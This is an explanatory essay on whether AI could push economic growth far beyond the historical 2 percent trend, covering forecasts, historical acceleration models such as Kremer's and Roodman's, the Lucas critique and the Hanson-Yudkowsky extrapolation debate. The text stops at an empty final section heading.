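# Economic growth curves and AI: whether past growth limits what comes next

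## The growth curves and the claim that AI breaks them

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period, normally a year. A loaf of bread counts as a final good, but the flour in it does not, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Statisticians take out inflation to get real GDP. They also divide by population to get output per person, because if a country's output and population both rise by 3 percent, the average person is no richer.

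Real output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. The growth economist Charles Jones notes this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), then asks whether AI will change it. Several prominent people in the AI industry think it will, and expect growth of 10 percent, 30 percent or more a year once machines can do most of the work that people do now. Most economists expect growth much closer to the historical rate. Both sides appeal to "growth curves", but they often mean different things by the term.

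### What the curves measure

Economists split growth into its sources with a simple piece of bookkeeping:

growth of output = capital's share of income × growth of capital + labor's share of income × growth of labor + growth of total factor productivity

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor. In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of national income (about the US figure). Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of growth, labor for 0.6, and TFP for the remaining 1.2. Economists usually attribute that remainder to better technology and organization, although it also includes errors in measuring the other terms.

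AI could add to more than one term in this sum. Data centers and robots are capital. Software that finds better ways of making things raises TFP. An AI agent that does an office worker's job resembles extra labor, but labor statistics count only people, so its contribution would appear under capital or TFP.

Two regularities have shaped the theory built on this bookkeeping: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and workers receive a roughly constant share of output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, trace both to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in 1957. If labor's share holds steady and output per person grows by 2 percent a year, average earnings also grow by about 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek find both regularities remarkably robust across industrialized countries, but they regard constant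 growth as a recent anomaly when viewed over longer horizons.

### Rates, levels and acceleration

An economy that grows at a constant percentage rate grows exponentially, so it doubles in the same amount of time however large it gets. For a growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At low rates, this is approximately 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years |
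|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | about 2,600 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 | about 1.1 billion |

Much of the debate uses 30 percent a year as the threshold for "explosive growth". *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the source of this threshold, which applies there to world output, not the output of one country. Davidson set it at ten times the world economy's average growth rate since 1900, which is about 3 percent a year.

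People are poor judges of such rates. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas therefore recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they calculate that an economy needs to grow 4.7 percent a year to be twice as rich in 15 years, and 16.6 percent a year to be ten times as rich. If growth stayed at 16.6 percent for another 15 years, the economy would be a hundred times as rich as today. They suspect that most people's estimates of how much richer the country will be would imply much lower growth than the rates they would name directly.

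A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires about 25 percent. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth in Asterisk, equates ten years of 20 percent growth with about 90 years of progress at the twentieth-century pace.

The exercise is a good check on careless claims about growth rates. It is a weaker argument that large changes in the level of output per person cannot happen, because it relies on what sounds plausible to people who have only known 2 percent growth. Growth of 2 percent for 150 years multiplies output per person by almost twenty, and probably few Americans in 1870 would have predicted that.

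Accelerating growth, which the literature calls "superexponential," differs from fast growth in that the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Suppose an economy starts out growing at 2 percent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The first doubling then takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the one after that 6.25. These doubling times add up to 50 years, so output becomes infinite in year 50, which growth theorists call a singularity. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the model must stop applying before then, presumably because something it leaves out, such as land, energy or the time it takes to build a factory, begins to limit growth.

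A lasting jump in annual growth from 2 percent to a steady 15 percent would be a regime change, but growth after the jump would be exponential again. A technology can also raise the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate. If AI makes the economy 20 percent larger over ten years than it would have been, annual growth is about 1.8 points higher for that decade and then returns to its earlier rate. Ten years of higher growth would look much the same whether the increase was temporary or lasting.

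### Who expects what

One of the boldest claims comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research, become far more capable than people, and then take over research in robotics and the rest of science. Economic growth could then reach "30%/year and beyond", with the economy possibly doubling several times in a single year. He compares this change to the Industrial Revolution and dismisses a rise in growth from 2 to 2.5 percent as the wrong scale. He also concedes that regulation and social resistance may well delay it. For example, the law might require human doctors and lawyers, and parents might insist on human nannies.

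Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects less. Moll and Imas cite a February 2026 *New York Times* interview in which he spoke of growth of something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he put the range at 10 to 20 percent and ruled out 300 percent. He mentioned 300 percent because computing power, he said, was growing threefold a year. AI hardware could no longer grow faster than the economy if it ever came to make up most of what the economy produces. Amodei also worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places with social ties to it, and barely change elsewhere.

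In August 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers on X to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas, who quote the post, take it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase does not specify a rate. One doubling over the decade requires growth of 7 percent a year, two require 15 percent and three require 23 percent, so Douglas may be closer to Amodei than Moll and Imas's reading suggests.

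Elon Musk endorsed that post. In December 2025, ForkLog reported, he predicted double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months and thought triple-digit growth possible in about five years. By September 2026, his guess for 2027 was about 4 percent, "maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026). The earlier prediction's window closes in June 2027, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Even 4 percent was far above any mainstream forecast for that year.

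Moll and Imas answered in September 2026. They think growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, while stressing that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. (Moll has nonetheless put up $40,000 in a wager on the matter, whose terms Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces.)

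Their baseline is more than twice the historical rate, and high by economists' standards. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects dated predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth. In the spring of 2023, for example, Briggs and Kodnani at Goldman Sachs predicted 1.5 percentage points, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek predicted 2.8. Added to growth of 2 percent, these give 3.5 and 4.8 percent.

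The camps disagree partly because they answer different questions. Aschenbrenner's 30 percent figure assumes superintelligence and machines that can do all human work. Moll and Imas predict what will happen by about 2040 and explicitly make no claims about 2080 or 2100. Someone could accept both views by thinking that full automation will take a long time. But Aschenbrenner and Douglas are talking about the 2030s, which Moll and Imas's forecast also covers, and the two sides' predictions for that decade can't both be right.

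### Three meanings of "the curves"

The simplest growth curve is a trend line drawn through past data and extended into the future. It doesn't explain what causes growth, but it has held through many upheavals. Jones, in an article that the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, lists electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. That is a good reason to doubt that a new technology will lift growth above 2 percent just because it is important, but the trend line can't establish whether AI will also leave the growth rate unchanged.

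Other "curves" come from models whose parameters researchers have fitted to the past. These models describe a mechanism, and the question is whether the numbers in it still hold. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that put different inputs into the same formula for TFP and reach very different conclusions. The formula essentially multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. With invented inputs, a 15 percent saving on 5 percent of tasks gives a gain of 0.75 percent, while a 30 percent saving on 40 percent of tasks gives 12 percent.

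*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, applies a larger model to three sets of assumptions about AI. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, growth reaches 15 percent, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, which would break both of Kaldor's regularities.

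The equations of growth theory, before anyone puts numbers into them, set no upper limit on growth. Moll and Imas, despite their doubts about the 2030s, write that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and they derive explosive growth from a version of the Solow model, the textbook account of how saving and investment build up an economy's capital. Trammell and Korinek's literature review similarly finds that if machines become a close enough substitute for workers, almost any standard set of assumptions gives radically faster growth and a falling labor share. They note that capital and labor are complements at present, so more machines are of limited use without people to work them. But that relationship was estimated from economies whose machines could not do most human work, and it need not hold once machines can.

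Economic theory does not rule out 30 percent growth, and the argument that it does mistakes the trend line for the theory. Aschenbrenner's remark that such growth "follows fairly straightforwardly from economists' models" is also a poor argument for expecting it. The growth does follow if one assumes that AI and robots can do all human labor and that firms build and use them at scale, but the equations cannot be used to predict when, or whether, those conditions will hold.

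### Capability is not output

AI capability is what a system can do, such as prove a theorem, write a program or drive a truck. GDP measures what people and firms buy, at the prices they pay. Capability can grow much faster than GDP, and Jones gives the standard example. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, and US growth over those decades stayed near 2 percent.

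Part of the explanation is that an industry adds to GDP growth roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of the economy. Software spending is about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist, so doubling software output in a year would add about 2 percentage points to that year's GDP growth. If software prices then fell faster than use grew, software's share of the economy would shrink, and the next doubling would add less.

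The other part is delay. Amodei and the skeptics disagree less about this than one would expect from their numbers. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. Amodei told Patel that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" might exist within one or two years, but he was much less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it would perhaps take another year or two, and conceivably five. An AI-designed drug, for example, still has to go through trials, approval and manufacture. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, while Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman on monetary policy.

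GDP can also miss benefits that do arrive. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI's largest benefit will be additional decades of healthy life, which could matter more to people than any change in the growth rate. GDP measures spending on medicine, not the years of life gained. A cheap pill that replaced a long and expensive course of treatment could even lower GDP.

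## Steady growth since 1870 and the longer acceleration before it

Past growth shows two trends that lead to conflicting forecasts when extended. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870. World output, which economic historians have estimated back to 10,000 B.C. and beyond, has grown at a rising rate for most of that time. Davidson calls the forecast of continued steady growth the "standard story" and that of further acceleration the "explosive growth story". The first trend is in output per person and the second is in total output, which until about 1800 grew mostly because the population did.

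### A century and a half at 2 percent

Davidson sees only one real departure from the US trend, the Great Depression. Electrification, antibiotics and the other great inventions since 1870 did not shift the trend, even though some of them automated parts of research. Charles Jones, in an article that Conversable Economist quotes, points to better scientific tools and equipment, which made researchers more productive. These examples matter for AI because people who expect faster growth often treat a technology that speeds up research as a special case.

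Computers are the closest precedent for AI. Desktop computing power has risen a hundred-million-fold since the early 1970s, or about 45 percent a year for fifty years. Output per person grew 2 percent a year over the same period, rising about 2.7-fold. Jones attributes the gap to the work that computers left to people. A machine can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The comparison is therefore good evidence about AI that assists researchers and office workers, but much weaker evidence about AI that also takes over those decisions.

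Jones also suggests in a set of slides that all these inventions may have kept growth from slowing below 2 percent. On the most pessimistic version of this view, AI is the latest great idea and will hold growth at 2 percent for a while longer. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) finds that rising education and a rising rate of investment in ideas have added to US growth since the 1950s. Such forces are temporary, since people can't, for example, spend ever more of their lives in school. Davidson, too, considers stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth slows. If they are right, growth does not return to 2 percent by itself.

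Economists' long-range forecasts mostly follow the steady trend. In the most comprehensive survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson could find in 2021, the experts' average forecast was per-person growth of 2.1 percent a year, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that the rate would stay below 5 percent. But the survey's organizers had given them growth data for 1900 to 2000 and nothing about earlier millennia or advanced AI, so the forecasts mainly reflect what economists conclude from the twentieth century.

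### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The blog essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates compiled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling after A.D. 0 took about 1,000 years and the next about 600. Later doublings took 200 years, then 100, then 40, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Since 1975, doubling times have lengthened to 20 years or more.

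In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 24 estimates of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population down. The formula nevertheless matched actual population until the 1990s, as Shendruk (2026) shows in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026.*

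World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, when Roodman published *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Growth in world output had slowed less, so Roodman repeated von Foerster's exercise with output, from 10,000 B.C. to 2019. In his model the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy, but it also varies by chance, so each simulated history has different booms and disasters. One of his first twenty simulations reached infinite output by 3000 B.C., and others had not reached it by A.D. 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, plus or minus 16 years.

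That margin assumes that the model is right, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt it. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and ran it forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated paths. In similar tests for 1870 and 1913, actual output was higher than in 90 percent of the paths. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. These errors in both directions make the model a poor guide to dates.

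The general pattern doesn't depend on Roodman's curve. In his data, as Davidson reports, growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 B.C., 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. Many simple curves through those points reach 30 percent within a few decades. Whether to extend such a curve depends largely on what caused the acceleration.

### The population-and-ideas loop

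The best-known explanation comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Any number of farmers can use the same plow design, though only one at a time can use a given plow, and inventing the design takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

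Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that population grows whenever income per person rises above a certain level and shrinks whenever income falls below it. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, which Kremer sets to 1:

output = A × p^α

income per person = A / p^(1 − α)

Better technology raises income, and crowding on the land lowers it again. The exponent 1 − α is land's share of income. If population always adjusts until income is back at its old level, then

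growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1 − α)

With a land share of one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people. The last step is the assumption about inventors, which makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population, or g × p, where g stands for research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

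A population twice as large grows twice as fast, because more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. Living standards barely change in the process, which fits what historians know of most of the past.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 B.C., by 0.037 percent a year from then until A.D. 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from A.D. 1 to 1600. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the equation requires.

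His other test uses a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several regions that had shared much the same technology. Larger regions had more people, so they should have produced more inventions and ended up more densely populated.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
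| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The ranking by technology was the same as the ranking by land area. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, which mainland Australians had, and the last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. Luck probably doesn't explain the order, but other differences between the regions might, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World, it predicts a density for the Americas of 0.056, about a sixth of his estimate.

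### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The simple version of Kremer's model leads to infinite population, just as von Foerster's curve did. His fuller version doesn't, because raising children takes time. As technology improves faster, population growth eventually can't keep up, and income per person begins to rise. At first, higher incomes mean more surviving children, but beyond some level of income people have fewer children and population growth falls. By this explanation, von Foerster's curve failed because people became richer and chose smaller families, without any need for famine or plague.

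Davidson dates the break to around 1880. Before then, higher output increased labor, capital and technology. Afterwards, it still funded machines and research but no longer led to a larger population. The feedback from capital and technology alone was too weak to keep growth accelerating, so the leading economies settled into steady growth, with more researchers offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The date fits the rich countries better than the world as a whole, where population growth continued to rise until the 1960s.

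Roodman gives an example of the complete loop. An economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Output has quadrupled, so investment in the next generation does too. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If labor stops growing in response to output, output in every later generation is lower than it would otherwise have been.

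AI could put labor back into the loop, because an economy can use its output to buy the chips, electricity and software that make up AI systems that do research. More ideas would then raise output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Davidson's argument requires AI that can substitute very effectively for people, both in research and in producing everything else. If AI can do that, he thinks we should expect growth to accelerate by default, because the earlier loop made it accelerate.

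The new feedback loop might also run much faster than the old one. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but that machines able to replace human labor might remove this limit. Building a data center takes far less time than raising a scientist. How far the feedback would go still depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which we can't determine for machines from history before 1880.

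### What the early data can support

All of this relies on population figures that nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 B.C. to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In a passage Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones, who wrote the book, admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

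The output figures add little independent support. To estimate output in 10,000 B.C., Roodman multiplies four million people, the same number as in Kremer's table, by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Other long series of world output also start from population and assume that income hardly changed. Errors in the population estimates therefore carry over to the output estimates.

Modest errors in the early population estimates can change the result. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who otherwise defends continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, concedes that being wrong by a factor of 1.5 about the population in A.D. 1 could matter a great deal. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 B.C., 170 million in A.D. 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth rose from about 0.038 percent before A.D. 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If the true figure for A.D. 1 was 255 million, growth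 instead fell from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. Kremer argues that errors in the early data matter little because growth was so close to zero that even a large proportional error is tiny in absolute terms. This is a good defense of the claim that ancient growth was far slower than modern growth, but it doesn't help to establish how growth changed between 10,000 B.C. and 1500.

One argument for a large acceleration needs almost no early data. The economist Lant Pritchett made it in 1997, and Benjamin Jones, another economist, calls it "quite definitive" in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's study. People can't survive below a certain level of consumption. Jones puts US income per person today at about 100 times that minimum. Income has risen almost twentyfold since 1870, so it must have been roughly five times the minimum then. If it had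 grown 2 percent a year before 1870, the average American would have been at the edge of starvation around 1790 and well below it in 1700. So income per person must have grown far more slowly for most of history. This proves that growth sped up, but the change could have been either gradual or sudden.

### Continuous acceleration or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits two versions of this idea to world output since two million B.C. One simply adds the periods' growth curves together. In the other, which he prefers, an old way of producing things can either compete with its successor or complement it. A revision from May 2000 gives these doubling times:

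| Growth mode | Simple sum | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

If another transition resembled the earlier ones, Hanson's preferred model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the change could come within a century. The narrow range is misleading because it is based on only three past accelerations, one of which is the shift from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. The simple sum model gives a doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years.

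The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since. In the model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when world growth should be halfway between the two modes' own rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year.

Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy. He found very little support for it, and thinks that a single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. This would weaken the case for another acceleration, since a one-time change with its own particular causes need not happen again.

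Roodman's reply to Garfinkel is that strict proportionality is the wrong thing to test. He writes the relationship as

growth rate = s × (output)^B

where s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and proportional to output if B is 1. Any value above 0 still produces acceleration and, eventually, infinite output. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Garfinkel's evidence against a value of 1 leaves this weaker claim standing, though the data behind it are no better. Roodman also accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and puts significant weight on the possibility that those episodes are all in the past.

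Christiano adds that a model with three separate growth rates fits the data since 1500 terribly, even though it has more numbers to adjust than a single accelerating curve and so should fit better. He also describes how steady processes can produce what looks like a jump, when a small part of the economy grows much faster than the rest but goes unnoticed in the totals until it is large. For example, an automated sector that doubles every year or two would add about 5 percentage points to total growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy. On that account, unchanged growth today is little evidence of whether such a sector already exists.

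Better evidence on the timing comes from England. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If production methods had improved, the same number of workers would have earned more in 1630 than in 1300. They found no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

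English productivity began to grow two centuries before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution, and then sped up. That doesn't look like a single jump around 1800, or much like a smooth climb from antiquity, although Bouscasse and colleagues can't rule out a smooth climb because the growth that Kremer's figures imply for 1200 to 1500 is too slow for their method to distinguish from zero. They also attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, as steam power replaced energy sources that needed fields and forests. An economy can grow faster when an input that was limiting it becomes less important, even if productivity improves only a little faster. Labor could be the next such input if machines can do the work.

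### From 3 percent to 30

Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated, by whatever path, but denies that this makes 30 percent growth plausible. Davidson had pointed out that growth had risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and that another tenfold rise would bring it to 30. Jones objects that the ratio depends heavily on which ancient growth rate is used as the starting point. From 0.03 percent, growth has already risen a hundredfold, and from zero it has risen infinitely. The solid historical fact is that growth rose by about 3 percentage points, and nothing in the record resembles a rise of nearly 30.

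Jones also points out that 30 percent growth would raise income roughly 1,000-fold in 25 years, while all of history has raised it 100-fold above the starvation threshold. He describes this as repeating the whole of human progress ten times over, which overstates it somewhat. A 100-fold gain is two tenfold steps and a 1,000-fold gain is three, so the increase would be one and a half times all past progress. That would still be extraordinary in 25 years, and Jones expects existing equipment, infrastructure and the people who profit from them to obstruct it.

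In a response published with Jones's review, Davidson argues that large gains may not require exotic infrastructure. Average output per person in the world is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year, using only goods and services that exist today. But the rich spend much of their money on homes in desirable places and on help from other people. AI might supply something like that help, but it can't give everyone a home in the same place.

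Davidson concedes that the ratio is too sensitive to rely on heavily, but he still thinks it is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 30 percent growth out of hand. He imagines two economists arguing in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and might do so again. The other says that 3 percent growth would be absurd, and turns out to be wrong. The point is fair, though Davidson chose the year with hindsight. An economist could have made the same argument in 1910, soon after world growth first passed 3 percent, but more than a century later growth has not reached 30 percent. The loop explains why, because by 1910 people in the leading economies were using their higher incomes to live better and have fewer children.

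## The case for abandoning a curve fitted to the past

If growth settled near 2 percent because richer people stopped having more children, then a technology that turns income directly into workers removes the reason for the trend. The argument has four steps:

1. A trend is a guide to the future only while the causes behind it persist.
2. Steady growth rested on human workers and human researchers, whose number does not rise with income.
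3. Once AI can do their work, an economy can use its income to buy more workers and researchers.
4. From then on, the 2 percent trend is no longer a guide to growth.

The argument for abandoning the curve removes a reason to expect 2 percent growth, but it doesn't give a reason to expect 30 percent. It also applies only to AI that can take over most of the work. AI that makes workers faster but still needs them leaves the cause of the old growth rate in place.

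### Lucas and the parameters that moved

The first step has a long history in economics. In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models to compare government policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), described these models roughly as follows:

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ stands for a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data, such as how much of an extra dollar of income households spend. To compare two policies, they changed the policy and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects decisions people make while trying to anticipate the future, including future policy. A new policy changes what people expect and therefore what they decide, so θ changes too.

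The standard example is the Phillips curve. Past data showed lower unemployment in years of higher inflation, and models fitted to that data implied that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a time when the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed stopped, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. The United States then had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

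Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but he denied that this was evidence of how they would perform under a different policy, because forecasters stayed accurate by constantly refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors. A model can therefore forecast each coming quarter accurately and still be useless for a long-run question. By the same reasoning, a century of successful 2 percent forecasts, made while people did the work, is weak evidence about an economy in which machines do it.

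Lucas did not make that extension. His mechanism was changing expectations, and in a footnote he treated technological change as a separate source of drift in the parameters, one that a "random walk" probably describes well. A random walk takes an unpredictable step up or down each period, so the best guess of its future value is its present value. Taken literally, this favors the skeptics, who could keep today's parameters for their central forecast and widen the margin of error each year. People who expect explosive growth need the stronger claim that AI will move the parameters a long way in a known direction.

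There is also little evidence on how much the critique matters in practice. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) remarked in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* that economists had put relatively little effort into testing it, more than 25 years after Lucas published it.

Some people who model an automated economy have the same worry about their own work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes its subject as a regime change in what firms are, how they produce value and what workers do, but its parameters come from before that change. It therefore relies on results that depend only on whether a mechanism is present and which direction its effect goes, and it treats the sizes of effects as illustrative.

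### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what may be extrapolated

Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the same problem in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008) starts from psychologists' distinction between two ways of predicting, for example, when you'll finish your Christmas shopping. You can take an "inside view" and imagine each step, or an "outside view" and ask when you finished last year. The outside view is usually more accurate, because imagining the details makes people too optimistic. Yudkowsky accepts this for problems that resemble many earlier ones. But he argues that when the underlying causes have changed, people can't agree on which earlier cases are similar, so the best they can do is reason about the causes and settle for loose, qualitative conclusions.

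His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. In 2008 he had no objection to extending the trend to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent machines, because every data point came from human engineers, whose brains all ran at the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, progress should speed up, though he declined to say by how much.

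Hanson's *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008) replies that new theories are far too easy to invent. It argues that a theory should first prove itself on familiar cases, where plenty of evidence can expose its mistakes, and that for distant and unfamiliar events we have little choice but to use concepts that have already worked elsewhere. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

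Hanson's own extrapolation, from the sequence of growth modes, predicts a sudden jump rather than continued 2 percent growth, though he put the chance that the sequence would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed about which kinds of reasoning can justify forecasting a break, and Hanson's standard seems right. It also helps the modern argument about growth more than it helped Yudkowsky in 2008, because the four steps above need only labor, capital and research, which economists have tested for decades. Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had largely worked out himself, such as "optimization power".

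Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he connects it to Lucas. He recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his graph showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after $1,000 could buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, since chips improve because engineers improve them, and faster engineers should improve them faster. His alternative can be written as two equations:

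human researchers: growth rate of chip speed = k

researchers that run on the chips: growth rate of chip speed = k × chip speed

With human researchers, chip speed doubles every 18 months. If the researchers are programs that move to the new chips after each doubling, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9, the third 4.5, and so on, so that the calculated speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky calls this calculation just as naive as Kurzweil's and doesn't believe the 36-month figure. But he thinks progress would accelerate, unless chips happen to become much harder to improve at exactly the moment when machines take over the research.

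Yudkowsky also complains, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), that people who take the outside view choose different sets of past cases and get different answers, which he calls "reference class tennis". Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligence to earlier progress in chips, while Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry. A commenter compared it to prophecies of a new world, and put their success rate at zero. Forecasting economic growth has the same problem, because the record since 1870 and the record since 10,000 B.C. support different predictions. Hanson replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that the important question is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are.

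### Coey's version for fitted models

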